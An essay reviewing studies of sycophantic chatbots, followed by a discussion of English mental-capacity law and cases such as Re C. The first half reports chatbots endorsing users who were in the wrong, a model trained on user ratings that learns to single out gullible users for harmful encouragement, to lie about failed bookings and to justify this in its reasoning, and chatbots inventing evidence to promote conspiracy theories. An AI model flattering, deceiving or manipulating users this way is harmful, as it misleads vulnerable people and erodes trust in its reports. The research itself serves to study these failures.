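Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how readily chatbots agree. They gave 11 language models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of people's behaviour, and counted how often a reply explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people, which appears to mean percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, for example, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

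They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants each had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set up the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of the participant's actions.

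In these live chats, participants whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those whose chatbot did not. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or mend things. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to return to it with similar problems. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those the AI had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had agreed with.

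The preference for agreement was modest. In the live chats, participants rated the quality of agreeing chatbots 0.46 of a point higher than that of disagreeing ones, so many people must have rated disagreement about as highly as others rated agreement. The reasons people gave matter more for judging their interests. Participants often described the agreeing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they wanted an outside opinion and thought they had got one, their approval was based on a mistake about the chatbot, and an informed-preference theory would discount it.

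It is less clear whether the agreement was against the participants' interest. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report, in a preprint of the same title, that they deliberately asked participants in the live study for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Nobody established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. Not apologizing may also hurt the other person more than the participant. Because Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, they could not say how people would have rated a neutral reply. They had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

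### Choosing among three chatbots

Each participant in those experiments saw only one kind of reply, so none of them chose agreement over an alternative. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people each describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. One affirmed the participant's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the one that affirmed their views, compared with the third expected by chance.

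People who picked the agreeable chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, and they found their choice easier to talk to than the other group found theirs. But they were no more likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

These reasons make the preference harder to dismiss. The man with the tablets welcomed agreement because he mistook it for the truth, but a person who wants to feel understood, and does, has made no such mistake. She got what she wanted, according to a theory that counts only what people can detect in their own experience.

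She might have got it without the agreement, though. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers used a second pass of the model to remove validating and affirming language, which may have removed acknowledgement of people's feelings as well as agreement with their views. Some of those who chose the affirming chatbot might have been just as happy with one that acknowledged their distress without giving an opinion on their conduct.

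Choosing an affirming chatbot may also have a drawback that users cannot notice. In a separate three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. People with the affirming chatbot felt more understood by it and found the conversations more helpful. But they ended up less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. To notice this effect, users would have to compare their lives with the ones they would have had with a different chatbot. The difference is small, however, and the researchers had planned the measure only as exploratory. Someone who knew about the difference could still reasonably choose the affirming chatbot.

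How strongly people prefer agreement also depends on who is asked and how. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, which develops chatbots, used a language model to grade three public collections of human choices between replies. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

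When users made invalid claims about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may judge replies with values more explicitly in mind. The two groups also differed in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. If it is right, a developer who wants to follow people's preferences has to decide whether to ask people which answer they like or to have them judge replies with values in mind.

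### What a model learns from users who reward agreement

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings, and the researchers repeatedly retrained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on those ratings. The study dates from late 2024, some months before OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o.

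In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by background details that suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Standard tests for sycophancy did not detect the change because the chatbot behaved well with most users.

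The remedies only partly worked. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. But when the chatbot's task was booking tickets, the resulting model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged users from booking at all. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always presented the harmful encouragement as good for the user. A model's stated concern for a user's well-being is therefore no more reliable than the user's approval as evidence that the user benefits.

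Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, that this targeting depends on whether the model can identify the users who want agreement. They trained another small model with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. When that wish was stated during training, the model mostly learned to excuse the users who had it, much as Williams and colleagues had found. When the wish stayed hidden, the model became more likely to excuse everyone. Before training, it excused 34% of the people a Reddit forum had judged to be at fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised that rate by 3 to 4 points.

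Asking for honesty gave users no measurable protection. Some test messages ended with a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". On average, training raised the rate at which the model cleared people who were at fault by 11 percentage points when they made such a request and by 13 when they did not. So if the man with the tablets had thought it over in March and told his chatbot never to humour him, it might still have agreed with him in April because it had been trained on other users' momentary preference for agreement.

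Zhang and colleagues also tested publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable models more often excused people who were at fault and had asked for honesty than the models they were built from did, though the models also differed in other ways. Targeting may become easier as chatbots store more information about their users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

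### Telling people that a chatbot flatters them

People can recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than others, by 2.32 standard deviations. Noticing sycophancy can change what people want from a chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online posts, describes users who stopped confiding in chatbots and kept them for practical tasks. One wrote of the flattery, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

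But a general warning may not undo the effect of agreement, because a person can know that a chatbot flatters its users without knowing which of its statements about her own life are wrong. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 participants saw either no label or one of three. The mildest, which said only that they were dealing with AI, had no detectable effect. The other two warned about sycophancy, and the strongest also described its effects on relationships and well-being. These warnings changed how people saw the chatbot and reduced their dependence on it, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence.

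### Promoting a conspiracy theory and then correcting it

In a stronger test, researchers tell people exactly what was false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each one to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false. The chatbots were allowed to invent evidence in every study except the third.

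Conversations were brief, with participants sending four or five messages on average. Belief moved by a similar amount in both directions, unless the chatbot had to keep to the truth:

| Chatbot | Change after it argued for the theory | Change after it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o (814 people) | +11.9 | −12.9 |
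| Standard GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments (818 people) | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The averages don't show that large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against the theory. In the first study, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The accuracy rule worked partly because the chatbot sometimes refused to promote the theory when it had to keep to the facts. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true details and leaving out their context. In the fourth study, with 1,272 people, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief by at least 16 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

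Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory more highly than the one that refuted it. In the first study, they gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the refuting chatbot. They also said it gave them more new information and was more collaborative. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who talked to the promoting chatbot, and by 0.37 points in the other group. Participants judged both chatbots about equally unbiased, although 26.5% of the promoting chatbot's checked claims were false, compared with 11.8% of the refuting chatbot's. The ratings in the second study followed the same pattern, but the difference in trust was too small to rule out chance.

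Costello and colleagues suggest two reasons. Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the chatbot that refuted the theories had to challenge their judgement, while the one that promoted them could affirm it. Claims that contradict people's expectations may also seem more informative. Both reasons would help explain why a user might be grateful to a chatbot that misled him.

After the ratings, everyone who had talked to a promoting chatbot read a notice that it might have used false or invented information. They then had a second conversation, in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o went through the first one and rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second study, it dropped by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below that level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals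 from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the promoting conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction.

The second conversation did not simply reverse whatever the first had done. In the fourth study, people who had heard the case against their theory also went through a correcting conversation, and their belief stayed low. Still, the second chatbot may have partly worked by persuading people as the first one had, since participants who trusted AI more moved further in either direction.

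### How far this tests informed preference

The experiment comes close to the test that informed-preference theorists describe. People approved of a conversation and learned what was wrong with it, but then reconsidered only the conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues report how people rated their belief after the correction, but not how they then rated the chatbot, its arguments or their trust in AI. The participant who ended at 10% might have felt cheated, or might have enjoyed the argument and been glad of the chance to think it through.

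Some of the original approval would probably have disappeared after the correction. A person who rated an argument highly because of its evidence has little reason to do so after learning that the chatbot invented the evidence, but someone who liked the chatbot's friendly manner might still like it. To find out, researchers would need to ask participants after the correction whether they still approved of the first conversation and whether they would have wanted it had they known.

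The sample also limits what the result can show about users in crisis. The researchers excluded people who already strongly believed their own theory, so everyone in the sample was uncertain. Their belief had grown over a few messages, and the correction followed immediately, before anyone had quarrelled with a relative or stopped taking a medicine because of the belief. By contrast, the 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah changed his mind over about three months of treatment.

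A delusion differs from other beliefs in kind as well as in strength, because resistance to correction is part of what makes it a delusion. A study of people who change their minds when given evidence therefore cannot show how people with delusions would respond. If the man with the tablets received the same correction, he might decide that the second chatbot was working for the pharmacist. His failure to change his mind would not show that he preferred the first reply on reflection.

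## How clinicians decide that a patient's choice can be overridden

Doctors often treat people whose delusions resist correction, and they cannot wait for every patient to reconsider before deciding whether to respect a refusal. In most countries they also may not overrule an adult merely for choosing badly, so they look at how he makes the decision. Doctors usually respect a patient's choice about his own body if he has decision-making capacity. If he lacks it, someone else chooses for him and needs some account of what is good for him.

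### What an assessor looks for

In the 1980s the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso sorted the standards that American courts were using into four abilities. A patient must be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to him, reason with it, and express a choice. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, reports broad agreement on these four.

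Appelbaum and Grisso later built an interview around these abilities, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. The interviewer describes the patient's condition and the proposed treatment, asks him to repeat this in his own words, and asks whether he doubts that any of it applies to him. The patient then makes a choice, gives his reasons, and says how each option might affect his daily life. The interviewer scores each ability separately. No total score counts as a fail, so the assessor still has to judge whether the patient is competent.

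In England and Wales, doctors apply the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Under its opening principles, an assessor must assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it. She must take all practicable steps to help him decide, such as using simpler words or waiting until a sedative wears off. She must not treat him as incapable merely because his decision is unwise.

Under section 3 of the Act, a person cannot make a decision for himself if he is unable to do any one of these:

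1. understand the relevant information, including the likely consequences of each option;
2. retain it for long enough to decide;
3. use or weigh it in deciding;
4. communicate the decision by any means.

A person's inability to make a decision counts as a lack of capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes it. Whoever claims that the person lacks capacity must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true.

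The man who believes his pharmacist is swapping his epilepsy tablets would do well on most of this:

| Appelbaum and Grisso | Nearest part of the Act | The man with the tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Understand and retain | He can explain that epilepsy medicine prevents seizures and that stopping it is dangerous |
| Appreciation | No separate heading, but usually "use or weigh" | He doesn't think the warning applies, because he doesn't think his bottle contains the medicine |
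| Reasoning | Use or weigh | Given his belief, leaving the tablets in the drawer makes sense |
| Expressing a choice | Communicate | He says clearly that he won't take them |

He fails only on appreciation. English judges have had to fit this kind of failure into the Act's wording, and in 2007 James Munby reasoned that someone who does not believe information cannot really understand or weigh it. On that reading, the man lacks capacity to decide about his tablets if his belief is a delusion rather than an ordinary mistake. The finding would cover only that decision. Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018), in *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, studied inpatients with schizophrenia and related psychoses, and found that a patient can have capacity to decide about one of treatment or joining a research project but not the other.

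### The man who kept his foot

The leading English case on delusions and capacity is Re C, which the High Court heard in October 1993. C was 68 and had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, with chronic paranoid schizophrenia. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Re C*, he believed he had an international medical practice. When he developed gangrene in his foot, a surgeon advised amputating the leg below the knee and put his chance of surviving without the operation at 15% at best. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. But the hospital would not rule out a future amputation, so he asked the court to forbid it.

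*The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary on the case, sets out the evidence. C's own psychiatrist was sure that he could not make the decision. An outside expert thought that mental illness had reduced his capacity without removing it, and that C could understand and retain what the doctors told him but didn't really believe it and couldn't evaluate it. Nobody could tell whether mental illness or ordinary conviction made him doubt that he might die. His persecutory delusions did not extend to the people treating him, and he did not blame them for the state of his foot. The surgeon found the refusal unremarkable, since many of his patients had refused amputation, and the operation itself carried a 15% risk of death.

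The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993) reports that Mr Justice Thorpe divided a patient's decision into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. He found that C had capacity and ordered the hospital not to amputate, then or later, without C's written consent. He discounted the psychiatrist's opinion partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had lowered the risk, and he thought her fear for C's life had influenced her assessment of his mental state.

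The expert whose evidence the judge preferred said that C did not really believe the information, but the judge was satisfied that C believed it "in his own way". A stricter judge could have found against C on the same evidence. *The Right to Choose* points out that in every earlier case in this line, from 1989 onwards, the courts had decided that the patient lacked capacity, although cases tend to reach a court only when there is good reason to doubt it.

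The result is easier to defend because C's delusions were about running a medical practice abroad, and wanting to keep a foot makes sense without them. If he had refused because he thought the surgeon was an assassin, he would have had the same diagnosis but a much weaker claim to be deciding for himself. The man with the tablets resembles that second C, because his delusion is about what he is refusing.

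### The London patient's refusals

According to Shah and Morrin, emergency department doctors found that the London patient who had declined olanzapine on ChatGPT's advice lacked capacity to consent to admission because his insight was impaired. Weeks later, doctors at a private hospital found that he had capacity to refuse olanzapine, although his insight was still poor when he arrived there.

These findings are consistent because they concern different decisions. The decision Shah and Morrin describe in the emergency department was whether to come into hospital. To weigh that, the patient had to take seriously the possibility that he was ill and might accidentally hurt himself or someone else, but he recognised little wrong beyond his insomnia. Shah and Morrin do not report whether anyone assessed his capacity to refuse olanzapine there. Deciding about olanzapine requires a patient to know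 what the drug is for, what it does to him and what may happen without it. By the time he later refused it, he had taken it and knew what it was like.

His state of mind had also changed. At first his thoughts were racing, his delusions were fixed and he had barely slept. At the private hospital he was hypomanic, meaning his mood was raised but less severely, and he had already described the earlier episode as a psychosis. The decision was also less risky because he was living on a ward where staff would notice a relapse. Shah and Morrin do not give the doctors' reasons, so the private hospital may simply have applied a more lenient standard. His recovery doesn't settle whether the doctors there were right, because patients can choose well or badly whether or not they have capacity.

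The doctors also found that the patient lacked capacity to decide about using ChatGPT, and Shah and Morrin justify the "no ChatGPT" rule in his care plan partly on that ground. They accept that the rule limited his right to receive information under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and defend it as temporary, narrow and subject to review. They do not describe how anyone assessed this capacity. Presumably he would have needed to understand that a chatbot may agree with a user who is wrong, but the chatbot had been telling him that its answers were correct.

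### Detaining someone who can decide

Doctors apply a separate test when deciding whether to detain a patient. Under section 2 of the Mental Health Act 1983, a hospital may detain someone for assessment if his mental disorder is serious enough to warrant it and he ought to be detained for his own health or safety or to protect others. The section contains no capacity test. Capacity mattered in the London case because a patient who has it can agree to be admitted. This man could not give valid consent, so his doctors used the Act.

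Doctors may treat a detained patient's mental disorder without his consent. After three months they need either his consent or a second doctor's approval to continue medication, and that doctor can approve it even if the patient has capacity and refuses. English law therefore gave C stronger protection against losing his leg than it gives many detained patients against an antipsychotic, because amputation would have treated his foot and not his schizophrenia. A detained patient may have to take a drug he hates even if he reasons as well as a cancer patient who is free to refuse a life-saving one. Defenders of these powers reply that some patients are dangerous to others, and that mental illness can sway a decision in ways a short interview misses. But if confinement already keeps everyone safe, danger to others is a weaker reason to medicate someone against his will than to confine him.

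The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which became law on 18 December 2025, will narrow these powers. Doctors will be able to detain a patient for assessment only if the patient or someone else may otherwise suffer serious harm to their health or safety, and the nature, degree and likelihood of that harm justify detention. Detention will still not depend on whether the patient lacks capacity. Shah and Morrin mention a risk of accidental harm from the London patient's disinhibited behaviour, and under the new wording his doctors would have to argue that this harm might be serious.

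The Act also gives some weight to a detained patient's refusal of medication if he has capacity, or if he refused it in advance while he had capacity. Outside emergencies, doctors will need a "compelling reason" to override him, certified by a second doctor. A compelling reason exists whenever no suitable alternative is available or the patient has refused every alternative. A patient will therefore be able to refuse olanzapine if he accepts another suitable drug, but if he refuses all antipsychotics, doctors can still make him take one.

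As of October 2026, these changes had not taken effect. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists the few sections that came into force in February 2026, which mostly concern moving prisoners and other detainees to hospital and conditionally discharging certain offenders. Hill Dickinson's *Mental Health Act updates in force from 6 April 2026* (2026) adds two more, on the human rights duties of private providers and on children's admissions. The law firm Hempsons, in *The Mental Health Act 2025*, expects most other changes to take about two years, and Camden Council's guidance is that practitioners should keep applying the 1983 Act until the changes take effect.

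### Choosing for someone who has lost capacity

When a patient lacks the capacity to decide, many American states use a standard called substituted judgement, under which a relative or doctor tries to make the decision the patient would have made if he were capable. This resembles the informed-preference theories of philosophers such as Railton, except that the patient's relatives have to imagine his better-informed self. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies and found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted what patients would want in only about 68% of cases.

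When a person lacks capacity to make a decision, the Mental Capacity Act requires that it be made in his best interests. This limits paternalism because the decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, particularly anything he wrote down while he had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced him. She must also consult people close to him where practicable, and consider whether he might regain capacity in time to decide for himself. The Act does not rank these considerations. But if the person validly refused a particular treatment in advance, while he had capacity, doctors must follow that refusal even if they think it is bad for him.

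A patient's wishes can sometimes prevail even when he lacks capacity. Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?* (2015) describes Mr B, a man of 73 with diabetes, a severely infected leg and schizophrenia, who for years had heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. He would die without an amputation, possibly within days, but might live for a few more years with one. Like C, he refused, but schizophrenia had taken away his capacity to make this decision. In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge, Peter Jackson, began from the principle that a capable adult may refuse treatment whatever the consequences. Mr B did not have that right, but Jackson still refused to authorise the operation, because forcing it on him would have taken away his remaining independence for the sake of a life he did not want.

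Jackson gave weight to Mr B's religious beliefs even though they were bound up with his illness. He wrote that imagining Mr B without his illness and his beliefs made no more sense than imagining "an unmusical Mozart". Informed-preference theorists face this difficulty when a delusion has lasted for decades and there is no recent healthy self to consult. Under substituted judgement, someone would have had to invent a healthy Mr B and guess his opinion. Jackson could instead consider Mr B as he was, but that meant letting the illness help determine what was good for him.

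For the man with the tablets, either standard would favour treatment, since he has never wanted seizures. His distress would still count under the Mental Capacity Act, and might lead a doctor to bring in a neurologist he trusts before considering force. The Mental Health Act 2025 will bring the two standards closer together. When a patient lacks capacity, a clinician considering treatment under that law will also have to consider what the patient would probably want if he had capacity.

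### How many patients lack capacity, and do assessors agree?

In the best-known British survey, published in 2008, Gareth Owen and colleagues set out to assess 350 people admitted one after another to psychiatric wards in London. They found that 60% lacked capacity to decide about their treatment. The figure was 39% among voluntary patients and 86% among detained ones, so about one detained patient in seven could make the decision. Among patients with mania, 97% lacked capacity, compared with only 4% of those with a personality disorder. On these figures, the London patient's mania made incapacity likely from the start but did not prove it.

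Later figures depend heavily on which patients the researchers counted. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, a study of hospital records, found that patients lacked capacity in 63.6% of the admissions that staff had assessed. But staff had recorded assessments for only a minority of patients, probably those they were already worried about, so the share among all admissions may have been lower. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* reports that across 37 studies of psychiatric patients, a median of 29% lacked capacity to make treatment decisions. In another review it covers, estimates of how many people with schizophrenia and similar disorders could make medical decisions ranged from 26% to 67%. Those studies used different methods and patients at different stages of illness, so no single number describes psychiatric patients in general.

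Assessors can agree well about a patient's capacity under good conditions. In 2005 Ruth Cairns and colleagues had two researchers separately interview 55 psychiatric inpatients, up to a week apart, using Appelbaum and Grisso's interview and a clinical one. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.82. In a 1997 study by Daniel Marson and colleagues, five doctors watched recordings of people with mild Alzheimer's disease and judged their capacity without an agreed standard, and the kappa was only 0.14. The two studies involved different illnesses, but the contrast suggests that ordinary assessments on a busy ward may be less consistent than those in the 2005 study. Even strong agreement doesn't show that assessors are right, because they may share the same prejudice.

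### Should a dangerous choice require more capacity?

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, in *Deciding for Others* (1989), argued that the standard of capacity should rise with the expected harm of the choice, a view philosophers call the sliding scale. A frightened, confused patient might have enough capacity to refuse a sleeping tablet but not to refuse an operation that would save his life. He might still have enough capacity to accept the operation, since accepting is much safer.

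Their argument rests on what an assessor can get wrong. She may override a patient who could have decided for himself, or defer to one who couldn't. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the patient is capable, *W* is how bad it would be to override him if he is, and *H* is how bad it would be to defer to him if he isn't. Deferring is the better bet when:

*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently, *p* > *H* / (*W* + *H*)

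If wrongly deferring to the patient and wrongly overriding the patient's choice are equally bad, the assessor should defer whenever the patient is more likely than not to be capable. If wrongly deferring would be nine times as bad, she should defer only when she is at least 90% sure the patient is capable. These numbers are invented, and Buchanan and Brock wrote about levels of ability as well as certainty, but the formula shows why the stakes might matter even if the patient's mind stays the same.

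Critics such as Mark Wicclair object that a patient who understands an operation well enough to accept it also understands it well enough to refuse. If assessors can raise the standard for refusals, they can raise it until anyone who disagrees with the doctor fails. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert preferred to treat capacity only as an ability, and to ask openly whether an irrational choice is dangerous enough to justify overriding a capable person. Brock replied that people assess capacity to settle who should decide, so the harm that could come from choosing the wrong decider is relevant. Culver and Gert's approach has the advantage that a doctor must admit when she is overruling someone capable. But it also allows hard paternalism, which most defenders of the sliding scale were trying to avoid.

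English judges have accepted something like the sliding scale. In Re T (1992), Lord Donaldson held that a patient must have enough capacity for a refusal as serious as the one she is making. The court upheld a blood transfusion given to a woman who had refused it in writing under her mother's influence, and *The Right to Choose* suggests that the court favoured paternalism over autonomy in this borderline case. The Mental Capacity Act leaves less room for the scale. Whatever the stakes, an assessor has to show that incapacity is more likely than not, so she cannot insist on being 90% sure that a patient is capable before respecting a dangerous refusal. A more serious decision can still be harder to make, because there is usually more to understand and weigh.

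### Disagreeing with the doctor

Appreciation is the ability most open to abuse. If a patient denies that he has schizophrenia, his psychiatrist may record that he does not appreciate his condition. Then nobody who rejects the diagnosis can refuse the treatment, and the assessment tests whether patients agree with their psychiatrist. The problem affects psychiatry more than the rest of medicine. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a scoping review, lists a study by Owen and colleagues of 125 acute psychiatric patients and 164 medical patients. Appreciation best separated capable from incapable patients on the psychiatric wards, while reasoning did so on the medical wards.

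Appelbaum and Grisso would disqualify a patient from deciding only if his belief is substantially irrational, results from his disorder, and bears on the decision. Disagreeing with his doctor is not enough. The legal scholar Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia, would disqualify people only for beliefs that are patently false. Her rule would protect a patient who says that psychiatrists over-diagnose people like him, or that the last drug left him too tired to work. It would probably not protect the man whose tablets changed colour, because anyone can ask the supplier why they changed. Saks's standard would let some people decide for themselves even though they reason poorly, but it makes it much harder for doctors to mistake their own opinions for facts.

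The standard tests of capacity don't help when a patient has the facts right but the doctor finds his values disturbing. Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten girls and young women with anorexia nervosa, an illness in which people restrict their eating and dread gaining weight. Most did well on Appelbaum and Grisso's capacity interview. They understood that they might die, accepted that this was true of them, and could explain their reasoning. But some thought being thin mattered more than staying alive. Tan and colleagues called these "pathological values", meaning values that come from the disorder, and argued that they can undermine capacity even when a person passes the standard tests. In a study of hospital records, 6 of the 20 assessed patients with eating and other behavioural disorders lacked capacity, compared with two thirds of those with schizophrenia. However, 20 patients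 are too few to establish much.

Calling a value "pathological" may just mean that the assessor finds it unacceptable. Religious martyrs also rank something above survival. Tan and colleagues can reply that a value is suspect if it began with the illness and tends to end with it, which a doctor can check against the patient's history. But some of the young women regarded anorexia as part of who they were, and a value that began with an illness can still be a person's own. The origin of a wish therefore does not settle whether it should count, and the same is true of preferences that a chatbot produces.

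English judges usually ask whether the patient can weigh the relevant information. In 2012 Peter Jackson held that a woman with severe anorexia lacked capacity to refuse food because her fear of gaining weight overpowered every other consideration, and he authorised doctors to feed her against her will. In 2015 another judge, Alistair MacDonald, reached the opposite conclusion about a woman who refused dialysis after a suicide attempt had damaged her kidneys. Doctors thought her kidneys would probably recover, but she said she did not want to live without the glamour she had always valued. Some psychiatrists told the court that she could not weigh this information. MacDonald found that she could, and that she attached little value to a longer life on those terms. He also repeated Jackson's warning against judging people's capacity by whether their decisions seem good or bad, according to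 39 Essex Chambers' case summary, *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*.

The difference between these two women is hard to state without referring to their values. Both knew the facts, and both put something ahead of survival. The best distinction available is that the woman who refused dialysis had lived by her values for decades, while the other woman's fear was a symptom that left her almost nothing to weigh against it.

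### The objection from the disability convention

Some critics would abolish capacity tests. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others", and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states may not take away a person's right to decide because he does badly on a test of mental ability. It called for an end to substituted decision-making and best-interests decisions for disabled adults. If real efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences.

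The committee has a point about discrimination. Under the Mental Capacity Act, people lose the right to make a decision because of poor reasoning only if an impairment of the mind or brain causes it. Two people may therefore weigh the same information equally badly, and only the one with a diagnosis loses control of the decision. Many people with psychosis have also spent years being told what they really want, and a rule against overriding their will would protect them from doctors who assume incapacity too quickly. The committee would allow no exceptions to that rule, which goes further than Mr Justice Thorpe did in Re C. According to *The Right to Choose*, he favoured the argument that even the most vulnerable people have a right to self-determination, which should give way only in the most extreme circumstances.

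Opponents answer that a person's "will" and "preferences" can conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler treats a person's will as his deeper and more settled commitments, and his preferences as what he wants at the moment. The man with the tablets has a settled will to avoid seizures but currently prefers not to take the tablets. A supporter who has to choose between the two must ask whether something is disturbing his judgement, which is very close to assessing his capacity. A defender of the committee can say that the supporter would at least be trying to carry out the man's own will, and would have no authority to impose her idea of his good. This does constrain the supporter, but if she misreads his will, she may do the same things to him as a doctor acting in his best interests.

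To remedy discrimination, Szmukler and the lawyer John Dawson instead proposed applying one capacity-based law to every patient, whether the illness is physical or mental, and repealing the separate powers to detain and treat people on the basis of psychiatric illness and risk. A detained patient with capacity would then have the same right to refuse an antipsychotic as C had to refuse amputation. The committee would still object, because a person who failed the capacity test could lose the right to decide.

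Spain has tried to give patients more support in making decisions while still allowing involuntary admission. Europa Press' *Entra en vigor este viernes la Ley que refuerza la regulación* (2026) reports that a law due to take effect on 23 October 2026 bases mental health care on free and informed consent and on respect for the patient's wishes, will and preferences. If a patient cannot decide, staff must consult any wishes he recorded in advance. They may still admit a patient against his will in an emergency that threatens his life or physical safety or someone else's, but only after trying the voluntary alternatives and giving him the support he needs to decide. A court must approve the admission beforehand or, if it is too urgent to wait, within 72 hours of being told.

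## People who are vulnerable but able to decide

Capacity law lets others decide only for people who cannot decide for themselves. In another invented case, a woman of 62 loses her husband during a routine operation. She lives alone, sleeps badly and wonders whether the hospital is hiding a mistake, although it made none. Every evening she talks about her suspicion with a chatbot, which agrees with her. After a month she is sure enough to refuse an operation she needs herself. She understands the surgeon's warnings and weighs them against her distrust. Nothing is wrong with her mind or brain, so under the Mental Capacity Act she may refuse. Yet her gratitude to the chatbot seems no better a guide to her interest than the gratitude of the man with the tablets was to his.

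### What makes someone vulnerable

Robert Goodin, who proposed laundering preferences, also wrote an influential account of vulnerability. As Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) explain in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, Goodin thinks a person is vulnerable if someone else's actions could harm her interests. Whoever has that power has a duty to protect her, even if neither of them chose the relationship, and the duty grows with the power. Exploitation is most likely when one side controls something the other needs and can't get elsewhere. If a chatbot is the only listener the widow has at two in the morning, the company that runs it has a special responsibility towards her.

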